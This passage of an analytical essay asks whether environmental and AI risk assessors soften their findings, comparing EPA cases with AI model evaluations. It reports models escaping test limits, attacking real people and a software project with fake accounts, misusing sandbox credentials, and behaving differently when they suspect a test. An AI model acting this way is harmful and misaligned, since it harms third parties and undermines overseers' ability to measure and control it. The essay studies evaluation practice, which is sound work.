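After 50 clean trials, their belief falls from 50% to 38%. After 300, it would have fallen to about 5%. A body that wants calm can therefore run 50 trials and rely on readers to treat the result as if it had run 300. It may also have run only 50 because it lacked the resources for more. In either case, readers need to know how large a harm the test would probably have missed, and few press releases include this.

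### East Palestine

On 3 February 2023 a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, an Ohio village of about 4,700 people, and several cars caught fire. Five tank cars held vinyl chloride, a flammable, cancer-causing gas used to make PVC plastic. On 6 February responders who feared an explosion drained the vinyl chloride from all five cars and burned it. Two days later officials let residents return, after air tests found nothing above the levels officials considered a concern.

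Staff from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had arrived within hours of the derailment. They monitored the outdoor air for vinyl chloride, other volatile compounds, and the toxic gases that burning vinyl chloride can release. The railway's contractors, working with EPA staff, screened homes with handheld instruments. By late February they had screened more than 500 homes and detected no vinyl chloride or hydrogen chloride. On 21 February the EPA's administrator, Michael Regan, and Ohio's governor drank tap water on camera in a resident's home. Their demonstration was safer than John Gummer's with a beefburger in 1990, because the state had tested the municipal water.

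Meanwhile, residents reported headaches, rashes and sore throats. The clean results applied only to the day of the visit and to the chemicals and concentrations the instruments could detect. Andrew Whelton, an environmental engineer at Purdue University, argued that some of the equipment was not sensitive enough to show that a building was safe.

Researchers from Texas A&M and Carnegie Mellon drove a mobile laboratory through the area on 20 and 21 February. Their averages for benzene, toluene, xylenes and vinyl chloride were below the levels of concern for longer exposures, much as the EPA had found. But they found acrolein, which irritates the eyes and airways, at up to six times the local rural background. The agency seems to have been right about the best-known chemicals, but acrolein may have been more relevant to someone with a sore throat.

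The EPA's handling of dioxins is harder to defend. Dioxins are toxic, long-lasting compounds that can form when chlorinated chemicals burn, and they settle in soil. The EPA did not test for them at first. Its officials argued that dioxins are present almost everywhere, that nobody had measured them in the village before the fire, and that readings for other chemicals indicated that a large release was unlikely. Ohio's two senators asked for tests on 18 February. On 2 March, 24 days after the burn, the agency ordered Norfolk Southern to sample for dioxins, and Regan said he was responding to residents' concerns.

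Until then officials had relied on an assumption when they could have collected data. The assumption may well have been right, since the EPA later reported that dioxin levels in the soil were similar to those elsewhere. The missing baseline was also a real difficulty, though soil from upwind could have served as a comparison. But a resident who heard in mid-February that tests had found nothing dangerous could not easily have known that nobody had tested for dioxins.

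The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates railway accidents, concluded in June 2024 that the burn had been unnecessary. The vinyl chloride's manufacturer had doubted that the feared reaction was under way, but the incident commander never heard this. The decision to burn rested on an overestimate of the danger. Also in 2024, a contractor who had worked on the EPA's chemical-sensing aircraft complained that it had flown too late and collected too little data. The aircraft made its first survey the day after the burn, a delay the agency blamed on the weather.

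None of this shows why the EPA waited to test for dioxins. The dates fit a wish not to frighten people, but they also fit a sincere view that the results would be hard to interpret. The case is better evidence of how a reassuring message can obscure a gap in testing than of anyone's motive.

### Pressure to approve new chemicals

Pressure on assessors in another part of the EPA is better documented, though it had little to do with keeping the public calm. A company that wants to make a new chemical in the United States must first notify the agency, which normally has 90 days to assess it. Companies often submit little toxicity data, so assessors estimate the chemical's hazards from those of similar chemicals. A manager can make the new chemical look safer by choosing a less toxic one for comparison, or by treating an untested hazard as absent.

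In 2021 several scientists in the programme complained, through an advocacy group for public employees, that managers had removed hazards, including cancer and harm to unborn children, from their assessments or pressed the scientists to remove them. In September 2024 the EPA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, upheld complaints of retaliation from three of the scientists. Investigators described a push to clear a backlog of applications and said managers saw staff with scientific objections as obstacles.

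These findings were about how managers had treated the scientists and did not settle whether the agency had misjudged particular chemicals. A year earlier, the inspector general had reported that the programme lacked complete written guidance for its decisions. Without that guidance, it is hard to tell an improper change to an assessment from an ordinary disagreement between toxicologists.

Hardly anyone outside the industry had heard of these chemicals, so there was little public fear to calm. Managers wanted decisions on time, and applicants wanted approval. Yet a reader who knew only that hazards listed in the drafts were missing from the final version might have blamed a wish to reassure the public.

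### Which AI harms get a verdict

AI companies have two reasons to prefer a mild assessment. They want to release products quickly, and they want customers and governments to feel comfortable with them. Most of the examples below come from Anthropic because it publishes long assessments and has let an outside group review parts of them, which makes its mistakes easier for outsiders to find than those of a company that publishes less.

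With each new model, Anthropic publishes a system card describing its tests. Every few months it also publishes a risk report covering its models as a group. The risk reports concentrate on three kinds of catastrophe: misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions in a high-stakes setting; AI that automates research and development; and help with chemical or biological weapons. They give no separate overall verdict on cyber-attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 devotes a long chapter to cyber tests and describes the model's cyber abilities as the strongest of any model the company had released, so the omission is hardly concealment. But someone who reads only the verdicts will learn less about hacking than about rarer dangers.

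Some of these risks have no accepted assessment method, so a company can't be accused of departing from one. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that the EU's code of practice asks companies to use "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that experts have not agreed on what these are. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail and estimate the chance of each, but a general-purpose AI model can fail in ways that nobody has thought to list.

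### How hard the tester looks

Elicitation is testers' term for drawing out what a model can do. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, because it had poor instructions, no suitable tools or only one attempt, or because safeguards made it refuse. Serious testers therefore switch safeguards off, supply tools, and try many times. If a model succeeds in 5% of attempts, a single attempt will probably suggest that it can't do the task. With 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

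A tester who prefers a low score can get one just by stopping early. Readers usually can't check for this, because they don't see which prompts went untried.

Anthropic's biology tests for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, show that results can be difficult to interpret even when a company works hard on its tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the system card on an exercise in which participants had 16 hours to work on demanding problems with the model. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in the other 14 of 16, said they could not have finished in that time without it. But no submission had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for help with novel weapons. The teams also reported significant trouble with the product and its tools, and the company said this was not necessarily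 the model's fault. Better tools might have produced better plans. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but wanted to know what score would have changed it.

A smaller test can miss harmful behaviour, as an incident in Britain shows. In July 2026 staff at AISI found that models in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people outside the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs. At that rate, AISI would have seen none of these actions about 31% of the time if it had run the test only five times. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. If that happens once in 43 runs on average, another batch of 43 would miss it more than a third of the time.

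An organization that searches its records after an incident must also decide how hard to look. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests, and disclosed three. Staff had used AI agents for the search because there was so much material and they wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Staff came across the set in August while preparing files for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI. Anthropic published the mistake, which it had found partly because it had to gather files for an outsider.

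Outside testers also have limits. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing and scope of any assessment that depends on private information. An outsider can thoroughly investigate the questions the company has agreed to and still miss the most important one.

### When the model suspects a test

A capable AI model may recognise a test and behave differently. The EPA's chemists did not face this difficulty, because a chemical behaves the same whether or not anyone is measuring it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend.

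Invented numbers show why this matters. Let a model break the rules in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 20% when it doesn't. A tester whose scenarios arouse suspicion 96% of the time will measure:

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 20% ≈ 1.8%

If the model suspects a test in only a tenth of real cases, it will break the rules about 18% of the time in use. The tester counted correctly, and more runs of the same kind would only make the wrong figure more precise.

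The rate of unsafe behaviour by Mythos 5.2 in real use is unknown. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from the model as low. In a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment), the model used outside files or credentials in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. This is a large improvement if it reflects how the model behaves elsewhere. But Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than the company's other recent models did, and acknowledged that this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

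Anthropic did publish the caveat, which bears on the evidence for the rating, but the remaining complaint is that nobody has estimated how large its effect is. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of transcripts in Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 out of 10 for test awareness, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score that high means the investigators linked the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. cheema argues that the system card gives little or no estimate of how those choices changed, so readers can't tell how far to adjust the rating.

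Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is, if it treats people it believes are simulated in ways it would never treat real people. An evaluator who wants calm might use this to explain away bad results. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI rebuilt the July test in simulation. They found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

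Newer models behaved better in these experiments. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or a greater awareness of being evaluated. Anthropic has an interest in crediting its training, but that explanation could still be correct.

### Filling the gaps

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, relying partly on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a no. That can matter in a small survey. If four people say no and a fifth doesn't reply, it would be accurate to report that nobody said yes, but not that all five said no.

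METR also criticised the survey's size and framing, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its verdict. METR still agreed with the verdict, because evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests, supported it. An assessment can be badly argued and still correct, as the EPA's assumption about dioxins may have been.

A more serious gap was in the safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. A security blogger's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the company found that one of its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, had left a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic then made its rating for known weapons less favourable. Whoever wrote the earlier rating had presumably assumed that the filters worked as designed, much as the Southwood group's successors assumed that slaughterhouse controls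 did.

These slips made the risk look smaller, as did the incomplete search of transcripts. That is a little suspicious, but people who look for overlooked problems will find almost only errors of this kind. Anthropic also made a mistake in the other direction, which someone trying to play down the risk would not have made. The summary of its system card for Mythos 5 called alignment risk "low" where the body had "very low", and Anthropic corrected it in June 2026.

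### A threshold at two

Under their safety policies, AI companies set thresholds in advance and promise stronger precautions when a model crosses one. The company usually writes the threshold, runs the test and decides whether the model has crossed it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among other changes, updated thresholds for automated research and for novel chemical and biological weapons. A company can have good reasons to rewrite a threshold, because tests that seemed hard a year ago may now be trivial. But a threshold that can move as the results approach it protects the public less than a fixed one.

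Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace of progress compared with the period before AI assistance. In August it told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the document. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

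"Not yet by a factor of 2" was an honest best guess, but it also made a finding almost at the threshold sound safely below it, much as a wide "low" grade does in the economists' models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low. However, it found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which was meant as an early warning.

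When an estimate is this close to the threshold, small choices of method can decide which side it falls on. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores estimated a speed-up of 1.9 for October 2026. Other assumptions about how difficult the tasks were gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fitted the data about equally well. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision in November that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either.

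How a company responds to a risk estimate depends on who bears the burden of proof. An estimate of 1.97 calls for no action if the company acts only when it has shown that a model is over the line, but for immediate action if it acts unless it can rule that out. "Cannot rule out" sounds alarming to a layperson and evasive to a journalist, but it can be the more protective wording. In May 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Its February 2026 policy puts less emphasis on ruling dangers in or out and more on overall judgements of risk, according to *Section 2*, a set of unofficial notes on a later system card. Overall judgements can take in more evidence, but they are harder for outsiders to prove wrong.

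An assessor can also call a result inconclusive. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a higher tier of harmful manipulation. The company classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. Both objections are sound, but they would apply equally to a reassuring score from the same test. If the company listed each test's flaws before running it, readers could judge whether it treats reassuring and worrying results the same way.

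### From many findings to "low"

In the August report, Anthropic reached its verdict on misalignment through eight main claims, each graded in words. One is that a severe hidden fault affecting the model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims have weaker grades of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they would fail for different reasons. Suppose each of four checks has a 30% chance of missing a fault. If they fail independently, the chance that all four miss it is under 1% (0.3⁴), but it stays at 30% if a single cause defeats them all. Anthropic's four lines of evidence are fairly varied: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of the actual training, and tests of the finished model. But a model that recognises tests could weaken more than one of them, and the company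 lists among the report's limitations that such recognition may be more common than it believes.

The grades are also open to interpretation unless a company attaches a number to each. The report calls catastrophic harm from such a fault "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean a 5% chance of the fault and "somewhat likely" to mean a 60% chance of mitigation, which leaves a 2% chance of a fault that isn't mitigated. Another might read the same words as 0.5% and 75% and arrive at 0.125%, one-sixteenth of the first reader's estimate.

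Anthropic's overall verdict has become less reassuring over the past year. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records a verdict of "very low but not negligible" for the risk that the company's models at the time would sabotage human efforts. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic kept the "low" rating for Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz, who often criticises the company, tentatively agreed.

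This history counts against the idea that the company decides on a calm verdict and then looks for arguments to support it. The company raised the rating shortly before a stock market flotation, which a firm that cared only about calm would not have done. No known letter, draft or witness connects any of the ratings to how the public might react. The record does show small errors and generous readings close to a threshold, but ordinary optimism about one's own product would explain them just as well as a wish to reassure would.

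### How AISI words its conclusions

AISI avoids most of these problems by giving no overall verdict, in line with its founding paper. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung, then two of its leaders, wrote that its tests "are not 'government safety certificates'". The institute reports what a model did under stated conditions and usually leaves others to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

In December 2026 AISI wrote plainly that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems "are weakening" and that "Alignment is not solved". A company could have described the same findings as a low but increasing risk, and might have been right. Readers can learn from AISI's wording whether things are getting better or worse, but not how worried to be.

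The July incident was a harder test of AISI's candour, because AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and so had to explain its own conduct. In its account of the investigation, AISI (2026) wrote that no real-world harm had resulted, but called this "still a serious incident" and described the attempted attack on the software project in the same paragraph. An agency anxious to reassure people might have reported only the lack of harm. Nothing in these texts suggests that AISI has softened a finding to keep the public calm.

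The drawback of the testers' restraint is that most people want to know whether they are safe, and a minister or a company will tell them if the testers won't.

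## What is published, when and in whose words

Suppose testers at a government institute find that an unreleased AI model helps untrained people with a laboratory step that matters for making a biological weapon. Thirty of 100 volunteers succeed with the model's help, and ten of 100 without it. Their report includes the model's name, the step and both figures.

The developer lent the model voluntarily and asks the institute to leave out its name. A security official asks it to leave out the step, because an attacker would learn from it where the model is most useful. The institute's press officer thinks "tripled" will frighten people and writes "some improvement" instead. The minister's office then moves publication to next month, after an investor conference. The public eventually reads that tests of a recent model found some improvement in a laboratory task, which is true and based on a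 sound assessment.

The example is invented, but most public findings about risk pass through a similar chain.

| Who | What they can change | Usual reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | The date, by asking for another check | Accuracy |
| Developer | Names and product details | Commercial confidentiality |
| Security officials | Methods and examples | Information hazard |
| Press officers | The headline, the summary and the adjectives | Clarity, or the wish to avoid alarm |
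| Minister's office | The date, the setting, and whether anything appears at all | Policy, or the wish to avoid alarm |

### Why outsiders can rarely tell the reason

An information hazard is a good reason to withhold a finding, because publishing it would help someone do harm. Commercial confidentiality protects a company's secrets, and a tester who broke it might not be given more models to test. A finding may also be withheld to avoid alarm, which protects public calm or something that depends on it. Officials can describe all of these reasons as "sensitivity", and they can't fully explain an information hazard without releasing the harmful information.

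Withholding results from attackers and withholding them to keep the public calm tend to involve the same results, because frightening results are often useful to attackers. Suppose a body runs 100 tests and 50 of the results are worrying. It withholds 30 of those because they would help an attacker, and publishes the other 70 results. About 71% of the published results are reassuring, compared with 50% of all the results. The public record would be the same if the body had withheld those 30 results to keep people calm.

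Outsiders can learn a little from what a publication leaves out. An information hazard can justify omitting a method, but it seldom justifies milder wording. Commercial confidentiality should cover flattering details as well as embarrassing ones, though companies readily waive it for the flattering ones. Neither is a good reason to delete advice on how people can protect themselves. To learn more, an investigator usually needs the drafts, and in one well-known American case an investigator found some.

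### New York's air on 18 September 2001

On 11 September 2001 hijackers flew two airliners into the World Trade Center in New York, and both towers collapsed within two hours. Dust containing asbestos, lead, glass fibres and concrete settled over Lower Manhattan and got into offices, schools and homes. Fires burned at the site until December. The EPA began sampling on the first day, although it had to evacuate its regional office half a mile away and the police restricted access to the site.

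A week after the September 11 attacks, the EPA's administrator, Christine Todd Whitman, said she was "glad to reassure" the people of New York and Washington that their air was safe to breathe. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA's Response to the World Trade Center Collapse* (2003) compares this statement with the test results the agency had on that date.

| Pollutant | Sampling began | First results |
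|---|---|---|
| Asbestos in dust | 11 September | 12 September |
| Asbestos in air | 12 September | 13 September |
| Benzene in air | 16 September | 17 September |
| Mercury in air | 16 September | 18 September |
| Cadmium, chromium and manganese in air | 16 September | 20 September |
| Dioxin in air | 16 September | 28 September |
| PCBs (toxic industrial chemicals) in air | 16 September | 28 September |
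| Fine and coarse particles in air | 21 September | 4 October |

The EPA therefore called the air in a district covered with dust safe three days before it began to measure airborne particles. Its data on asbestos were much better but still had gaps. By 17 September, particles had overloaded the filters of 24 of its 69 air samples, so it could not analyse them. More than a quarter of its dust samples exceeded the 1% limit for asbestos. That limit came from what one type of microscope could detect and had no basis in health research. The day after Whitman's statement, an EPA branch chief wrote in an email that 1% "is not a safe level of asbestos".

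Officials from the EPA's regional office later told the inspector general that "safe" had referred only to long-term effects on healthy adults in the general public from asbestos in outdoor air. It did not cover short-term illness, children, old people, indoor air, other pollutants or workers at the site. The agency's 2001 press releases generally left out these limits, except the one for site workers. A parent about to sweep dust out of a child's bedroom could not have known from them that the assurance did not apply there.

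### What the White House changed

On 12 September the chief of staff to the EPA's deputy administrator emailed senior colleagues that the National Security Council, which advises the president, had to clear all statements to the media. An official at the White House Council on Environmental Quality handled the clearance. The EPA's head of communications recalled that for three or four weeks she could not issue a press release without that official's approval.

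The EPA Office of Inspector General found drafts of only two releases. One was dated 14 September, and the EPA issued it two days later after making every change the White House official suggested.

| Draft | Issued release |
|---|---|
| Dust from Water Street showed "higher levels of asbestos" | Outdoor air met workplace standards and was "not a cause for public concern" |
| Seven dust samples contained 2.1 to 3.3% asbestos, and the EPA defines material with 1% as containing asbestos | The same figures, now "slightly above the 1 percent trigger" |
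| The samples raised concern for cleanup workers and for people returning to offices near Water Street on Monday | Deleted |
| No such statement | The head of the federal workplace safety agency says it is "safe for New Yorkers to go back to work" in the financial district |

"Slightly above" was a poor description of the highest reading, which was more than three times the trigger. The workers' week began the next day, Monday.

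Someone had also rewritten the release of 13 September. The draft described asbestos as hazardous in this situation "even at low levels". The issued version omitted that sentence, and its headline read that the agency "Reassures Public About Environmental Hazards". The inspector general found no record of who made these changes or why, and the head of communications did not remember seeing the draft.

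She did remember two other pieces of information being left out. The EPA's position was that residents should hire trained asbestos cleaners, and she said the White House official had removed this advice from a release. He had also discouraged her from publishing the effects of particles on people with particular sensitivities, saying that health information should come from New York. The published releases referred residents to the city's health department for cleaning instructions.

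The chief of staff told the inspector general that final approval had come from the White House, and that officials had considered national security and the wish to reopen Wall Street. The Associated Press reported in 2003 that President George W. Bush's senior environmental adviser also defended the White House's role on national security grounds. It is hard to see how a terrorist could have used a sentence about dust on Water Street or advice to hire a cleaner, though security may well explain why the White House wanted one office to clear everything during an attack whose extent nobody knew.

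The edits are more consistent with the aim of reopening Wall Street. That depended on office workers feeling safe enough to return, so calming the public was again partly a means to another end, this time an economic one. White House officials chose not to meet the investigators, so the EPA's account of their motives is largely unchallenged.

The EPA's acting administrator replied that coordination with the White House was normal in a disaster of this size, that Whitman had been answering public concern about asbestos, and that the inspector general had put too much weight on press releases. A Senate committee report in September 2003 found that neither the EPA nor the White House had acted inappropriately and called the agency's response "phenomenal", according to the trade magazine ISHN. Asked on NBC News earlier that month whether an EPA release had been misleading, Nikki Tinsley, the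 inspector general, said it was "surely not telling all of the truth", as quoted in the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Senior EPA Specialists Comment Today on Deletions of Warnings About 9/11 Toxins*.

Tinsley's office found no evidence that the EPA had tried to conceal its measurements, which the agency put on a public website with interactive maps. Someone who distrusted the headline could look up the asbestos readings, but most people had no reason to, and the maps could not show that nobody was yet measuring particles.

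### Whether the air was safe

Whitman's statement may have been largely right about the outdoor air. In a draft evaluation more than a year later, EPA scientists concluded that the outdoor air after the first few days was unlikely to have harmed the general public. Independent experts generally agreed that asbestos levels outside the site did not significantly raise the long-term risk. The EPA and the city analysed almost 10,000 air samples for asbestos. Of those taken in September, 30 exceeded the level that schools must meet after asbestos removal, as did seven taken between October and May.

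Rescue workers fared much worse. In preliminary results from the Mount Sinai School of Medicine, 78% of the workers sampled had lung ailments and 88% had ear, nose or throat problems in the months after the attack. The EPA's releases had generally advised these workers to take precautions, so its reassurances to the public cannot explain most of this illness. But one of the deleted sentences had expressed concern for the workers.

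The reassurance probably mattered most indoors. New York City led the response to indoor dust until the EPA began to take over in February 2002. By then many residents had moved back, and a study indicated that most had not cleaned their homes as recommended. The EPA Office of Inspector General wrote that nobody knew the full extent of their exposure.

Later research by a public health registry linked the dust cloud to new cases of asthma among residents and office workers as well as rescuers. Since 2011 a federal health programme has treated people from all of these groups. But many of them breathed the cloud on the first day, before the EPA had issued any statement, and nobody can calculate how many of the others would have stayed well if the agency had kept its warnings. Whitman's statement of 18 September was over-reassuring regardless, because the EPA did not have the evidence for it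 at the time.

### What AISI keeps back

AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year. Ilott and Leung wrote at the time that AISI could not release all of its results because they "often contain sensitive material". That could mean instructions useful to an attacker, details of an unreleased product, or both. They did not mention public alarm as a reason, and no known draft or leak suggests that it is one.

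Outsiders have to take this largely on trust. The institute's founding paper doesn't specify who decides what it is appropriate to share. AISI tests models that companies lend it voluntarily, so a company can prevent a test, and any report of it, by withholding the model. *Guardrails for growth*, a report published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists statutory powers of access to models and mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in British policy.

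Members of Parliament can get information from the government by asking for it publicly. In a letter of 4 September, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked the AI minister what the government had concluded from an incident in July. Several OpenAI agents had escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. She gave him two weeks to reply and said she intended to publish his answer. MPs can use this method only for incidents they already know about.

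### The letter of 29 November

On Sunday 29 November 2026, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote a four-page letter to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They said current safety techniques "have significant limitations", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They added that there was no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

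They were also worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. They wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". Overall, they concluded that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they remained "highly uncertain".

Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports some of the evidence. AISI had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models since then were improving faster still. Over a year, doubling every five months makes the tasks 5.3 times as long, compared with 2.8 times at the eight-month rate.

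Burnham appeared before a committee of senior MPs the next day and read out the directors' conclusion, including their uncertainty. His office released the letter that afternoon. In it, a body inside a government that wants people to adopt AI, run by a former adviser to the prime minister, told the prime minister that nobody could yet show the technology would stay under control. The letter is evidence against the view that such bodies always play risks down.

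However, the letter was published because Burnham wanted it to be. The Prime Minister's Office wrote in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) that he had asked AISI to publish it. The directors may have hoped for this, but they had addressed the letter to him, and if he had kept it private there would have been no public record of it.

Burnham's words also reached the public first. PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026) appeared at 14:58, his office's summary at 15:14 and the letter at 15:24. The gap was too short to matter here, but in New York the public waited almost two years to learn how the White House had edited the EPA's draft.

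The warning also supported what Burnham announced that day. He was creating a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and wanted the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. He offered AISI's expertise to other countries. His office pointed to £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. A body that tests frontier AI may gain from such a warning. The previous week, a cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Burnham said there was evidence that it was AI-assisted. People were already worried, so it would have been hard to convince them with a calm message.

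Burnham told the MPs that it was not "all doom" and that he did not wish to be alarmist. Rishi Sunak had said the same about alarmism in 2023, just after advising people not to lose sleep. Burnham, however, used the disclaimer to introduce an argument for guardrails. His own phrase, "a dangerous tipping point", was less hedged than the conclusion he had read out, so if he changed the directors' message at all, he made it more alarming.

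AISI's explanation for the public was more balanced. Its *Technical primer*, released the same day, explains how companies use AI to build AI and gives reasons why progress "could slow down as well as speed up". Readers who looked beyond the speech could find this, just as New Yorkers could find the EPA's maps.

Two of the four guardrails in Burnham's proposed compact could conflict. One is that developers are open and that governments and the public hear about the risks. The other is that the public can be confident AI is "a force for good, not harm". These are compatible if developers earn that confidence by making AI safe. If they don't, telling people about the risks will lower public confidence. AISI is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting.

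The letter would be stronger evidence of independence if it had contradicted a policy that Burnham wanted to keep. AISI's account of its own mistakes in the July testing incident is better evidence in that respect, since it must have been unwelcome to both the institute and its ministers.

### The cyber results of 1 December

The day after the letter came out, AISI published test results on its own website. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run. AISI called this "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026".

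EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Counts like these let readers judge the strength of a result for themselves. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were 78%, it would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time, so the true rate on this network is probably higher.

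Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several conditions that made the task easier: the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI said in its introduction that the safeguards were off and explained that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use with safeguards on. That caveat will have calmed some readers, and it belongs there because it is true and affects what the result means. The EPA could have added a similar one-sentence caveat to its statement about New York's air.

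AISI named the company and the models and reported unflattering safety results for both. This is a good record, and publication looks much more routine here than for the letter. Publishing was also easy that week, because the prime minister had just told Parliament that AI-assisted cyberattacks were increasing.

### Four Chinese models and one American test

CAISI, the American government's testing centre, has a much more lopsided public record. Its parent agency, NIST, lists four CAISI evaluations of Chinese models on its news pages. One, in 2025, covered several DeepSeek models. The other three, in 2026, covered DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

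The clearest entry for American models is a joint test with the British institute before a model's release, from when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. A more recent joint exercise with the British could raise the count to two. The list may be incomplete, so the ratio is only rough. CAISI's 2025 report on DeepSeek also includes American models, but as the standard for measuring the Chinese ones.

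This doesn't show that CAISI tests American models less, or more gently. It works with American developers under voluntary agreements and may well hold results that it has not published. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 have open weights, which anyone can download, so CAISI needed nobody's permission to test them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had also told CAISI to look for flaws in the AI systems of America's adversaries.

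Commercial confidentiality, a promotional mandate, or a wish to keep Americans calm about American AI could each explain this record. Outsiders can test the confidentiality explanation. If it is right, CAISI should also publish evaluations of American open-weight models, since these need no consent either. If such evaluations stay rare while those of Chinese models continue, confidentiality will be a less convincing explanation.

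### Weaknesses without a name

In December 2026, two companies and several government agencies had to tell the public about a danger they could not safely describe. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The government spoke first, and The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that two official notices on 2 December differed in tone. In its own notice, the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In a joint statement, the agency and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat.

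Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both can be true if the threat is serious for some systems but neither imminent nor general. Still, a person who saw only one would have come away with a very different impression from someone who saw only the other.

In a joint statement published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, and "aren't an immediate threat to the public". NIST's new quantum-resistant encryption standards use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. The companies had reported their findings to the government and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when".

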